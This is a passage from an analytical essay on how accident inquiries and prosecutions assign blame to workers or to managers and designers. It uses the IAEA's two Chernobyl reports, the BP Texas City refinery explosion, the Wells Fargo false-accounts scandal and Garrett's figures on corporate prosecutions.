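Unions complain that accident reports blame workers and leave out what managers and designers knew. Outsiders can rarely check this, but they can for Chernobyl because the same expert panel explained the accident twice. In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), attributed the disaster mainly to rule-breaking by the plant's operators. In 1992 INSAG accepted that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule, and that the reactor had defects nobody had explained to the operators.

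The two official accounts are the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1, and *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. Both reports use the idea of safety culture, but they apply it to different people.

### The night of 26 April 1986

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet type of reactor that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and boiling water to carry away the heat. The plant's engineers planned to run a test while shutting the reactor down for maintenance. If the plant lost outside electricity, diesel generators would take over the cooling pumps after a short delay. The engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after losing its steam could power the pumps until then. Earlier tests had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly. Unit 4 had been producing electricity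 since December 1983 without passing this test.

The operators began to reduce power at about 01:00 on 25 April. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The Kiev grid controller then asked for more electricity, so the reactor ran at half power until 23:10. At midnight a new shift took over. According to David Mosey's account in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it was not the crew originally assigned to the test.

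Shortly after midnight the reactor was producing about 720 megawatts of heat, close to the level planned for the test and less than a quarter of its maximum. At 00:28, while an operator was switching between automatic control systems, power fell to about 30 megawatts. Raising it again was difficult because of xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a reactor's power falls. To compensate, the operators withdrew more and more control rods, which also absorb neutrons. By about 01:00 they had the reactor steady at 200 megawatts. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, who had written the test programme and was in the control room, decided that this was enough for the test.

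At 01:23:04 the crew cut off the steam to the turbine. For the next 36 seconds the instruments showed nothing that required action. At 01:23:40 the engineer at the reactor controls pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power was too high and rising too fast. The fuel then broke apart, and steam burst the reactor and threw off its lid. The accident soon killed 31 plant staff and emergency workers.

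### How a shutdown could raise the power

A reactor's power is steady when each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. Physicists call this average *k*, and measure any imbalance as reactivity:

reactivity = (*k* − 1) ÷ *k*

Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Most neutrons appear at the moment of fission, but a small fraction, β, appear a little later. This delay normally slows a rise in power enough for people and machines to control it. If reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and power can multiply many times within seconds.

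In an RBMK, steam adds reactivity. Graphite slows the neutrons so that they can cause further fissions, while the cooling water mainly removes heat but also absorbs some neutrons. When the water boils, the steam bubbles, or "voids", absorb fewer neutrons, so power rises and boils more water. Physicists call this a positive void coefficient.

The designers had calculated that if all the water turned to steam, reactivity would rise by about 2β at first and then fall until the reactor shut itself down. Measurements at working plants and later calculations put the increase at about 5β, with no such fall. The fuel's own heating counteracted this effect at high power but not below about a fifth of full power, and Unit 4 was at about 6 per cent.

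The number of withdrawn rods made things worse. Operators tracked it through the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption left in the core. The plant's procedures required a margin of 26 to 30 rods in normal running, the chief engineer's permission for anything lower, and an immediate shutdown at 15. Just before the test, the margin was about eight. The low margin increased the void coefficient and meant that most rods were at the top, where they would take longest to have any effect in an emergency.

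The procedures explained neither danger. They treated the margin as a way to keep power evenly spread across a very large core. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so.

The last defect was in the rods themselves. Below its neutron-absorbing section, almost every rod carried a length of graphite called a displacer. When the rod was fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so this is what probably happened when the engineer pressed the button:

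1. The rods started down at 0.4 metres a second, a speed at which they needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.
2. At the top of the core, the absorbing sections began to reduce the power.
3. At the bottom, the graphite pushed out the water, which took about three seconds (1.25 ÷ 0.4), and reactivity there went up.
4. The extra heat boiled more water, and the steam added still more reactivity.
5. Fuel channels burst, and the pressure lifted the reactor's lid and jammed the rods partway down.

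Engineers call this the positive scram effect ("scram" means an emergency shutdown). Its size depended on how many rods the operators had raised. Research after the accident found that the shutdown system strongly reduced reactivity when the margin was about 30 rods, but increased it for the first eight seconds when the margin was seven.

In 1986 the group believed that power had begun to climb at about 01:23:30 and that the crew pressed the button too late to prevent the accident. A later Soviet commission found no increase before they pressed it. In INSAG-7 the group was more cautious, saying that nobody knew for certain what started the surge but that the control rods it inserted were "probably a decisive contributory factor". On this account, pressing the button probably triggered the accident.

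### The accusations against the crew

In Vienna in August 1986, the Soviet delegation, led by the scientist Valery Legasov, blamed the accident on an "extremely improbable combination" of violations by the staff. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group found this plausible, looked for no alternative, and wrote its report in a week. It lacked the evidence to judge whether the plant's procedures suited the reactor. Its report, INSAG-1, called the operators' errors and violations "the major factors contributing to the accident", although it also criticized the design for relying too much on people doing the right thing.

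| Accusation in 1986 | What the group concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The crew ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No rule forbade it; the group had relied on what Soviet experts told it |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorize this, and did; it did not affect the accident, but it lasted far longer than the test needed |
| They blocked the automatic shutdown that would have followed the loss of both turbines | Procedures required this at low power |
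| They blocked shutdown signals for steam pressure and water level | The pressure change was allowed; they broke a rule about the water level, but a second level of protection still worked |
| An operator's mistake let power fall to 30 megawatts | There was apparently no operator error as such |
| They ran all eight main pumps at excessive flow | No rule forbade eight pumps, but some exceeded their flow limits |
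| They let the reactivity margin fall too low | True, and more dangerous than the group had realized, but they probably did not know the figure |
| They carried on with the test in the wrong conditions | True; they changed the procedure on the spot without approval |

One of the most serious accusations in 1986 was that the crew had blocked the automatic reactor shutdown triggered by the turbine stopping. The group wrote that this shutdown "would have saved the reactor", and that the crew should have let it operate as the test began. But it would have sent the same control rods into much the same core, 36 seconds before the crew's own attempt to shut the reactor down. The group accepted in INSAG-7 that this might well have destroyed the reactor.

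The reactivity margin is a more serious matter because the crew did break the rule on it. According to INSAG-1, an operator obtained a printout just before the test that showed the margin was far too low, and went ahead anyway. The Soviet commission found that the control room never had this result. Staff at another plant, Smolensk, calculated it after the accident from the computer's magnetic tape record of the reactor's condition. The crew probably did know that the margin was shrinking. The plant had also run below the limit of 15 for several hours the previous morning, and the commission assumed that this was deliberate, although the computer's figures were unreliable at the time.

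The rule required an immediate shutdown once the margin fell to 15. The commission thought that from about 00:30 an emergency shutdown would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If the commission was right, the crew could have caused the accident by shutting down the reactor after that time, as the rule required.

The best-supported accusation against the people in charge that night is that they changed the test. The group wrote that they "did not stop and think" when they could not restore the planned power. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, although nobody had done the calculations. But nothing in the rules suggested that 200 megawatts was dangerous, and the procedures even required operators to reduce power to between 200 and 300 megawatts after certain faults.

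The commission used those procedures to dispute the claim that the accident required an extremely improbable combination of violations. Suppose a reactor is at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods, and a fault automatically cuts its power to 200 or 300 megawatts. Xenon builds up, and within about an hour the margin could fall below 15 rods. Any shutdown after that, automatic or manual, could have led to the same explosion without the crew doing anything wrong.

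### Who knew about the defects

The first warning came in November 1975, when the first RBMK, at the Leningrad plant, had an accident that released radioactivity. The official cause was a badly made fuel channel. But the next year, the ministry responsible for the reactor's design set up a commission, which discussed how to stop the reactor quickly enough when steam added reactivity. The Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the RBMK, said the reactor needed an additional, faster shutdown system. The Leningrad crew, like the one at Chernobyl, had also run the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods. The operators at Chernobyl never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident.

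In late 1983, physicists starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania discovered that lowering the rods could add reactivity. Others found the same effect at Chernobyl's Unit 4. In December, the Kurchatov Institute warned that closer analysis would probably reveal "other dangerous situations". In February 1984, the chief designer's organization told the plants that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. It never imposed the limit, apparently because many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The limit was also weak, since it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

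Dyatlov later said that if the designers had revealed the problem, "operators would have been rather difficult to find" (quoted by Mosey in Nuclear Engineering International).

Less than six weeks after the accident, the authorities announced changes to the other RBMKs, including extra fixed absorbers, a higher minimum margin and a rule that most rods must stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Later they added 24 fast rods that could act within 2.5 seconds. The Soviet commission inferred from the speed of the first changes that the designers had understood the dangers all along. The designers do seem to have known about the defects, since engineers had proposed several of the remedies years before. It is less clear that they foresaw an explosion, and the commission itself thought they had never calculated how bad the consequences could be.

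The case against the officials who prepared the account for Vienna is stronger, because by August 1986 several Soviet experts had already blamed the design. On 1 May, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who led a safety research group at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director blaming the core's design and a poor understanding of its physics rather than the staff. He wrote to the country's leaders a week later. The institute then compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data, and only the one involving the rods' graphite displacers fitted. Yet after two meetings in June, which the same director chaired, a government scientific council blamed the staff for everything. The delegation in Vienna did not mention the rod defect.

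Foreign analysts helped to reveal the positive scram effect. Some of them modelled the accident, could not reproduce the surge from the Soviet figures, and looked for another source of reactivity. Soviet experts first publicly acknowledged the effect at a conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1987.

### The trial and the Shteynberg commission

By then the Soviet Supreme Court, sitting in the town of Chernobyl in July 1987, had convicted six men. Plant director Viktor Bryukhanov, chief engineer Nikolai Fomin and Dyatlov each received ten years. A shift chief, the head of the reactor workshop and a government inspector based at the plant received between two and five. The reactor's designers were not among the defendants. The shift foreman and the young engineer at the reactor controls had both died of radiation sickness in May 1986.

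Most of these defendants were not frontline workers, and the station's director had considerable authority, so the trial is not evidence that the Soviet state simply punished the lowest-ranking people it could find. But none of the six had designed the rods or decided to leave them as they were, and even the director was closer to the reactor's daily operation than the ministries and design institutes in Moscow were.

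The revision began with Nikolai Shteynberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had joined the Soviet nuclear regulator. In an interview decades later with Nuclear Engineering International, he said that in 1989 he told the regulator's chairman that he and his colleagues had evidence against the official account. The chairman warned him that an inquiry could have serious political consequences, but made him head of a commission, which started work in February 1990. The design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give it the reactor's recorded data. The deputy chairman of the Supreme Court then let the commission use the evidence from the criminal investigation, and papers collected for the prosecution helped the staff's case.

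Shteynberg's commission checked the staff's actions against the plant's procedures, and the reactor against the Soviet nuclear safety rules in force when officials approved it. The design broke at least nine articles of those rules. One of these articles required the designers' safety report to list every departure from the rules. The report listed none, so nobody wrote instructions to compensate for the departures.

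The commission also found four violations by the staff: the low margin, the disconnected emergency cooling, the changed water-level setting and the excessive pump flow. It stressed that it did not condone them and concluded that the staff's "erroneous actions" had initiated the accident. But it found that only the low margin had played a serious role. The plant's documents contradicted each other about the emergency cooling, so the commission counted its disconnection as a violation while the group in Vienna did not.

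The commission also cited psychologists who had compared the Chernobyl staff with staff at other Soviet nuclear plants and found them no better or worse. If so, any shift might have done much the same, and there is little support for explaining the accident by the attitudes of this particular crew.

Shteynberg had worked at the plant, and he represented a regulator that had its own reasons to criticize the designers. The group partly addressed this by printing his report in INSAG-7 alongside a second Soviet report, written by experts who included the reactor's designers. Shteynberg says the second report does not differ in principle from his own. He also told Nuclear Engineering International that the crew pressed the button simply because the test was over, although in 1991 his commission had said it could not establish why they pressed it.

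He thinks the original account persisted because the press had lost interest by 1992 and few people outside the industry read the revision. He still doesn't know why the delegation misled the world in 1986 when, by his account, the Soviet leadership had privately put much of the blame on the designers. He supposes that the ministry in charge of the designers persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

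### Dyatlov's reply

Dyatlov left prison in October 1990 because of ill health, having received a very large dose of radiation on the night of the accident. In September 1995 Nuclear Engineering International published his attack on the revision. He argued that the group had cleared the operators of particular violations but still held them responsible for the result. He complained that it described their actions as badly judged without explaining how they should have made up for design errors they didn't know about. He said the reactor was "in the state of an atomic bomb" and no instrument had warned the operators.

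He also tried to measure the operators' share. A change of 25 rods in the margin alters the void effect by about 0.5 percentage points. The crew were seven rods below the limit of 15, so their violation added:

7 × (0.5 ÷ 25) = 0.14 percentage points

The void effect was already between 2.5 and 3 per cent, so on these figures they had increased it by only about a twentieth. Dyatlov accepted that the crew had those seven rods "on their conscience", but said they were not what destroyed the reactor.

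The calculation is useful, but it covers only one of the two dangers of a low margin. The other danger was that the rods added reactivity during a shutdown when so many of them started from the top, and seven rods could matter much more to that danger. Dyatlov would answer that well-designed rods never add reactivity in a shutdown, wherever they start.

He was less convincing about the test. He said he had chosen 700 megawatts in the original programme only because he also expected to check some safety valves that needed plenty of steam. After the fall in power, he settled for 200 because it was enough, and not, as the group believed, because the crew couldn't go higher. If that is true, 700 was never a safety limit, which helps him, but it also means he freely chose to change an approved procedure during a reactor test.

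Mosey, who unlike Dyatlov had no personal stake in the matter, reached a similar view of the revision. He agrees that the crew may have been too ready to alter the test and disable protective systems, but thinks it neither fair nor useful to emphasize this, because the Soviet nuclear industry put electricity production first and its operators did the same. Shteynberg's commission had also said that the system of bonuses and penalties encouraged staff to favour production over safety. This pressure to produce explains the crew's habits well, but it applies equally to the designers, who worked in the same system.

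### What the group did not withdraw

INSAG-7 stated that it did not retract INSAG-1 and changed only the conclusions it specifically mentioned. It gave less weight to the Soviet view that the operators were almost entirely to blame, and more to the reactor's design and the poor regulation behind it. It also acknowledged that contradictory procedures and badly arranged instruments had put a heavy burden on the crew. But it still considered human factors a major cause, and called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged".

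In its harshest language, INSAG-7 called it "reprehensible" that the rod defect had been known for so long without anyone removing it. It also wrote that, "most reprehensibly", the staff had deliberately changed the test without approval, although they knew that the plant was not in the intended condition. The word "most" is hard to justify. The designers had more than two years to act on a written warning about the shutdown system, whereas the crew had no such warning and less than an hour between the fall in power and the decision to stay at 200 megawatts.

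The group's better argument was that the crew had withdrawn so many rods that even properly designed ones would have started too far out to shut the reactor down quickly. This would make the crew's conduct dangerous in its own right. But the commission pointed out that operators of the other main Soviet reactor type could withdraw their rods completely without breaking any rule. The group wrote that avoiding such a position should be "second nature to any responsible operating staff", but nobody had taught this staff why it mattered.

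### Safety culture in the two reports

The group says it coined the term "safety culture" in INSAG-1, its first report on Chernobyl, which blamed the operators. The term appears just after a description of "a remarkable range of human errors and violations". INSAG-1 said that plants needed properly reviewed procedures and a "nuclear safety culture" that managers should use "in conjunction with the necessary disciplinary measures". Elsewhere, it said that leaving the emergency cooling disconnected reflected the staff's attitude to breaking procedures.

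The group then widened its idea of safety culture. In a 1991 report on the subject, it traced safety culture back to national law and management practices. INSAG-7 concluded that the accident resulted from a deficient safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations", and that designers, builders and regulators lacked it no less than operators did. Shteynberg's commission went further, saying that the operators' ignorance of the reactor's dangers showed a lack of safety culture mainly in the designers and the operating organization.

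In 1986 the group said that disabling the emergency cooling system was a violation that revealed a bad attitude. By 1992 the group accepted that the chief engineer had authorized the step and that it had no effect on the accident, but still cited it as evidence of "an absence of safety culture". Critics of culture talk can point out that the group kept criticizing the staff after accepting that they had broken no rule. An operator accused of breaking a rule can ask to see the rule, but there is no similar way to answer a charge of poor culture. In fairness to the group, running a reactor for hours without a vital safety system, when the test no longer required it to be off, was careless whatever the rules said, and the chief engineer who authorized disabling it was not a frontline worker.

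The wider concept did allow the group to criticize people who had been nowhere near the control room, as its defenders can point out. An inquiry that looked only for operator error would have had no reason to discuss the design institutes or the weakness of the Soviet regulator. But the group changed its mind because of the rulebooks, the recorded data and the drawings of the rods, and the concept doesn't seem to have played a part. The group's findings about that evidence would read much the same without the word "culture". The accusations of 1986 came from a delegation that had left out the most important fact about the reactor, and the group would probably have believed them without the new term too.

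The wider charge also raises Silbey's worry that nobody in particular has to answer for the failure. The group ended its list of causes with a general lack of safety culture "at the national level as well as locally". Shteynberg's commission was more specific, identifying the offices responsible for the design and the proposals they had failed to carry out. Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that no employee of the organizations responsible for the design had ever apologized for the harm it did.

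## What did inquiries find after companies dismissed staff for breaking the rules?

Two months after the March 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP announced that it would discipline the people who had been running the unit, and it fired several of them. Wells Fargo, an American bank, dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Employees at both companies had done things wrong, but later inquiries found that more senior people had created the conditions for this and had been warned about those conditions. Some of those senior people also lost jobs or money, though usually later.

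### How the tower overflowed

The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. It included a 170-foot tower that separated light liquids from heavy ones. The procedure was to fill the tower to about 6.5 feet and let liquid flow out to storage as more came in. Instead, an operator closed the outlet valve, and the crew pumped liquid in for more than three hours without removing any.

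The tower overflowed, the pressure opened its relief valves, and the liquid ran into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors who had nothing to do with the start-up and were working in or near temporary office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

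### BP's first explanation

BP's interim *Fatal Accident Investigation Report*, dated 12 May 2005, concluded that operators had overfilled and overheated the tower. It also found that supervisors had been absent at key stages and had not checked that the crew was using the right procedure. The investigators admitted that the procedure was out of date, but said that following it would have prevented the accident. They listed the trailers and the blowdown drum among four "provisional critical factors". They also noted that investigations of earlier incidents at the unit had concentrated on training and procedures and had hardly examined how BP ran the unit.

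BP's public announcement on 17 May placed more emphasis on the crew's failures. In Petroleum News' *BP accepts responsibility for explosion* (2005), Ross Pillari, president of BP Products North America, says the root causes included poor leadership by the unit's managers and hourly workers' failure to follow written procedures. BP would discipline supervisors and hourly workers who were directly responsible for the unit on 22 and 23 March, with penalties ranging from warnings to dismissal. Pillari also apologized, promised compensation and said BP would modify or replace similar blowdown systems. But BP cited the crew's failures even when explaining the trailers, saying its hazard reviews had not foreseen that so many failures by the unit's staff could send so much liquid to the drum.

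The United Steelworkers replied within days. In EHS Today's *United Steelworkers to BP* (2005), regional director Gary Beevers says that nobody would have died if BP had taken the union's advice to connect the stack to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, and had followed its own policy on trailers. The union's president, Leo Gerard, promised to defend disciplined members against blame for mistakes made higher up.

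BP then withdrew part of its explanation. CorpWatch's *BP Admits Workers Were Not Root Cause of Blast*, a republished Houston Chronicle story, quotes spokesman Hugh Depland as saying, "We simply used the wrong language." The interim report had not identified any root causes. Industry guidelines described worker error as a symptom of an underlying cause and warned investigators not to stop there. The chairman of the subcommittee that developed those guidelines, then a BP executive, was working on BP's own investigation.

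Depland still called the workers' failures critical factors. BP's final report in December 2005 upheld that finding, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). But it also blamed management for failing to make process safety a priority and reinforce it, according to IndustriALL's *BP's Texas Oil Refinery Blast May See Criminal Indictments*. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, whereas personal safety concerns hazards such as falls and cuts.

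### What the crew did wrong

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board agreed with BP that the operators had made errors. The operators left the outlet closed. The night shift's log entry read only "Packed raff with raff", so the next shift couldn't tell from it how full the tower was. Two operators misunderstood each other about where to send the liquid. A trainee signed off on steps without knowing whether anyone had done them.

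But the tower's level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, it showed the liquid at about 7.9 feet and falling, when the true level was 158 feet. A second alarm, which should have sounded at about eight feet, did not go off, and the sight glass was too dirty to read. The control system showed the flows into and out of the tower on separate screens. The operators had probably been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Their supervisor had left for a family emergency, and nobody qualified replaced him.

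Earlier crews had also departed from the procedure. Computer records covered 19 start-ups over five years, including the fatal one, and in 15 of them operators had filled the tower beyond the range of its gauge. They did so because letting the level fall too low could damage the furnace. Managers had access to these records but did not review them or correct the practice. Reason's test is whether the same failure keeps happening to different people, and by that test much of the cause lay in the workplace. The board did, however, describe this crew's deviations as more serious than earlier ones, though similar in kind.

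One of BP's accusations, that the operators made things worse by failing to sound evacuation alarms, looks weak. The board accepted that the operators had too little time to sound them between learning of the overflow and the explosion, and computer records show that they used some of that time to shut off the furnace's fuel.

### What managers controlled

The operators couldn't replace the blowdown drum, whose design dated from the 1950s. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, but withdrew the citation in a settlement. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, replaced the drum in 1997 with similar equipment. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. Carolyn Merritt (2007), who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it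 much less severe. She also said BP had cut the unit's control-board operators from two to one in 1999, and in 2001 had given the remaining operator a third unit to watch.

The budget cuts began under Amoco too. Capital spending at the refinery fell by 84 per cent between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending fell by 41 per cent during the 1990s. After the merger, BP's chief executive ordered a further 25 per cent cut in cash costs, and Texas City nearly achieved it. The leader of another BP refinery thought the cut was unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, so managers at that level had some choice. Late in 2004, BP's refining executives demanded another 25 per cent cut in the next year's budget. Texas City's manager objected and got less than half of the money restored.

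The refinery also had a behaviour-based safety programme. In 2001 its managers said that unsafe acts caused 90 per cent of injuries, close to Heinrich's figure, and in 2004 observers reported 48,000 observations. The programme did not usually examine equipment, management or process safety. A strategy presented to a senior executive in July 2004 proposed relying on "more people-dependent and operational controls" rather than new hardware, to save capital. It acknowledged that staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for human error". This document supports the unions' complaint about the hierarchy of controls better than most of the evidence they cite, because in it the managers describe their own preference for the weaker controls and explain it.

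In the same year, the refinery adopted a "Just Culture" policy. The term usually means separating honest error from reckless conduct so that people can report mistakes without fear. BP wrote in the policy that it would punish only wilful breaches, but the manager also stepped up punishment to create a "culture of discipline". A business plan issued eight days before the explosion listed among the risks that staff were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences". In a survey consultants had reported in January, many employees said investigations were "too quick to stop at operator error as the root cause".

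The executives had such warnings, but they also had reassuring injury rates. Three people died at the Texas City refinery in 2004, yet that July its managers reported their best injury rate ever, and BP later raised the site's bonuses. In its calculation, BP counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. The head of safety for BP's refining business said executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved.

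BP set up the Baker panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's request. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that process safety was acceptable at all five of its American refineries, as Izundu wrote in the Oil & Gas Journal. It also found tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and a lack of operating discipline, so it didn't clear the workforce. Its job did not include establishing the causes of the explosion.

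### BP's review of its own managers

BP published its findings about the crew 55 days after the explosion. Its internal review of managers dates from February 2007, almost two years after the explosion, and stayed confidential until a court ordered its release that May. According to EHS Today's *BP Report* (2007), the reviewers sorted managers into four tiers of accountability, put four men in the highest, and advised BP to end their employment "on fair and just terms".

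| People named | What they could change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and shift supervisors | The valve, the heating, the handover between shifts | BP announced penalties up to dismissal in May 2005 and fired several |
| Don Parus, refinery manager, and Willie Willis, who managed the unit | Supervision, the siting of trailers, repairs within their budget | The review advised BP to end their employment |
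| Pat Gower and Mike Hoffman, refining vice-presidents | Refinery budgets and priorities | The review advised BP to end their employment |
| John Manzoni, head of refining and marketing | Priorities and spending across the whole business | The review put him in the second tier and did not call for his dismissal |

The reviewers wrote that Manzoni had not given process safety the same priority as commercial matters. They found that he "failed to implement his duties" (The Washington Times, 2007). He left BP later that year to run a Canadian oil company. The chief executive, John Browne, resigned two days before the review's release, but over a matter in his private life.

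Parus's case was more complicated than his place in the top tier suggests. BP replaced him as head of the refinery in May 2005, so it did act early against one senior local manager. As manager, he had commissioned the survey in which staff described being blamed, accepted its findings and asked London for money. But he had also led the campaign for discipline, and under him the refinery started up equipment that its managers knew was faulty.

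The review's wording softened between drafts. The BP executive who led the review testified that early drafts called managers negligent and the final one called them inattentive. Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, described his testimony in *BP Explosion Report ‘Toned Down’* (2007).

BP paid $21 million to OSHA in 2005 for 301 violations. In 2010, five years after the dismissals, it agreed to pay another $50.6 million after inspectors returned and found hazards it had failed to correct, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010).

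### Wells Fargo's false accounts

Wells Fargo's managers set sales targets for branch staff and aimed to sell each household eight of the bank's products. Some employees met their targets by opening accounts or ordering credit cards without customers' permission. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties for perhaps two million such accounts, and disclosed that it had dismissed about 5,300 people, including branch staff and some managers.

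John Stumpf, the chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the bank had given nobody an incentive to do bad things, and that the people it had dismissed did not reflect its culture. This use of culture differs from the ones Silbey discusses, because Stumpf was praising the company's culture rather than blaming a bad culture among the staff. On his account, the offenders had betrayed that good culture, so dismissing them was evidence in the bank's favour. A week later he apologized to a Senate committee and accepted responsibility, but denied that the bank had organized the misconduct.

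Seven months after the bank's disclosure, its independent directors blamed its leaders for its sales culture. Their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) drew on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. Fortune's *Wells Fargo Claws Back Millions from Former Executives over Accounts Scandal* (2017) lists the causes they found: an uncontrolled sales culture, the defensiveness of Carrie Tolstedt, who headed the retail division, and a chief executive who admired her too much. *Wells Fargo Board Blames Ex-CEO, Other Exec* (Keller, 2017) reports that senior managers had failed to heed warnings for more than a decade. They treated thousands of fired employees as rogues, then played down the number of dismissals when the board asked about it.

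The dismissals should have been a warning in themselves. A bank that fires one clerk for inventing accounts may have hired a dishonest clerk, but a bank that fires thousands for the same offence should examine what it rewards. Stumpf had a partial answer. The retail bank employed about 100,000 people, so it was dismissing roughly one per cent of them a year, and most people with the same kind of targets did not lose their jobs for cheating. (Nobody knows how many cheated without being caught.)

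The employees were also more clearly at fault than those at Texas City. An operator who overfills a tower because everyone does may think he is protecting the furnace, but a banker who opens an account in a customer's name without asking knows that the customer hasn't agreed. Pressure from a manager makes this easier to understand and may justify a lighter penalty, but customers still had good reason to want such people out of the branch. Only the bank's leaders could abolish the targets, and within days of the settlement they announced that they would.

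The "independent" directors who wrote the report were everyone on the board except the new chief executive, Tim Sloan, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They had an interest in its conclusions because they were judging managers whom the board was supposed to oversee. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that leading directors had pressed Stumpf to remove Tolstedt in late 2015. He refused, calling her "the best banker in America", and she stayed on for months. The board could have insisted, since it had the power to dismiss him. Bloxham (2017) argued in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the report had failed to find the root causes, prevent a repetition or restore trust.

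### What the bank's executives lost

Stumpf left in October 2016. Early the next year the board publicly fired four more executives and cut the bonuses of others, including Sloan, according to The Daily Herald's *Wells claws back $75 million from top execs in sales scandal*. In April it took back a further $28 million from Stumpf and $47 million from Tolstedt, bringing the total taken from executives' pay to more than $180 million, as Wells Fargo announced. These sums count against any claim that only junior staff suffered. But part of that pay had presumably rewarded sales figures inflated by false accounts, so the bank was partly recovering money it should not have paid.

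The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, brought cases against 11 former executives, eight of whom settled. Stumpf agreed in 2020 to pay $17.5 million and never to work in banking again. Tolstedt agreed in 2023 to pay $17 million and pleaded guilty the same year to obstructing a bank examination.

The other three contested their cases and did much better, eventually paying less than one per cent of the penalties first imposed on them. Those penalties, imposed in January 2025, totalled $18.5 million. The largest, $10 million, fell on Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail division's chief risk officer. The regulator found that she had failed to "credibly challenge" the bank's bonus scheme or set up effective controls (OCC, 2025). All three appealed. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that the other two,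 both former auditors, settled in April for $100,000 and $50,000, and that the regulator settled with Russ Anderson in October for nothing.

The regulator settled with Russ Anderson before the appeal court heard oral arguments, so the court did not decide whether she had deserved the penalty. Critics had objected strongly to the rulings of the administrative judge who first heard her case, which may have made the regulator doubt it would win. Law360's *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC* (2025) reports that the deal also dropped the ban on her working in the industry. The regulator told Banking Dive, however, that some restriction remained and that all 11 cases had been justified.

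## Who is prosecuted after corporate disasters?

Most of the cases against Wells Fargo's executives were civil, so the executives risked their money and careers but not prison. When American prosecutors settle a criminal case with a company, they usually charge none of its employees. When they do charge employees, most are middle managers. After an accident, the people nearest the hazard are often the easiest to charge, because prosecutors can show what they saw and did.

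### What Garrett counted

*The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015) provides the best general figures, covering 306 settlements that US federal prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2014. These were either deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file a charge and put it on hold, or non-prosecution agreements, in which they file none. According to Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes such deals, the company pays a fine, agrees to reforms and promises to commit no more crimes. Prosecutors usually drop any charges after two or three years. Most agreements also require ethical training for employees, according to The New York Review of Books, so staff may have to take a course because of a crime that began with senior managers.

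| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with companies | 306 | |
| Agreements where prosecutors also charged individuals | 104 | 34% of agreements |
| Individuals charged | 414 | |
| Individuals convicted | 308 | 74% of those charged |
| Individuals jailed | 128 | 42% of those convicted, 31% of those charged |

In 202 of the 306 agreements, prosecutors charged no individuals. When they did, about 15 per cent of the individual cases ended in dismissal or acquittal, which Garrett says is far more than is typical in federal white-collar cases.

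The people charged included 13 company presidents, 26 chief executives and 28 chief financial officers. Together they made up 16 per cent of the total, or 30 per cent if the 59 vice-presidents are included. That is a large share for such a small group of employees, and it counts against the idea that prosecutors never charge senior executives. But the figures don't show how many executives should have been charged and weren't. They also don't show that prosecutors mainly pursue frontline workers, since Garrett describes most of the defendants as middle managers.

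His figures cover corporate crime in general, including bribery and fraud, and few of the cases involve anything like an explosion or a train crash. The figures also leave out companies that pleaded guilty, as BP did after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

A scapegoat is usually a person punished more severely for a failure than their control over it justifies. Garrett mainly applies the word to the company, which is punished while the people who committed the crime go free. But he also describes a risk that lower-level employees will be "thrown under the bus", because prosecutors often depend on the company for evidence about who did what, and senior people may control the company's negotiations with them.

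### The Deepwater Horizon cases

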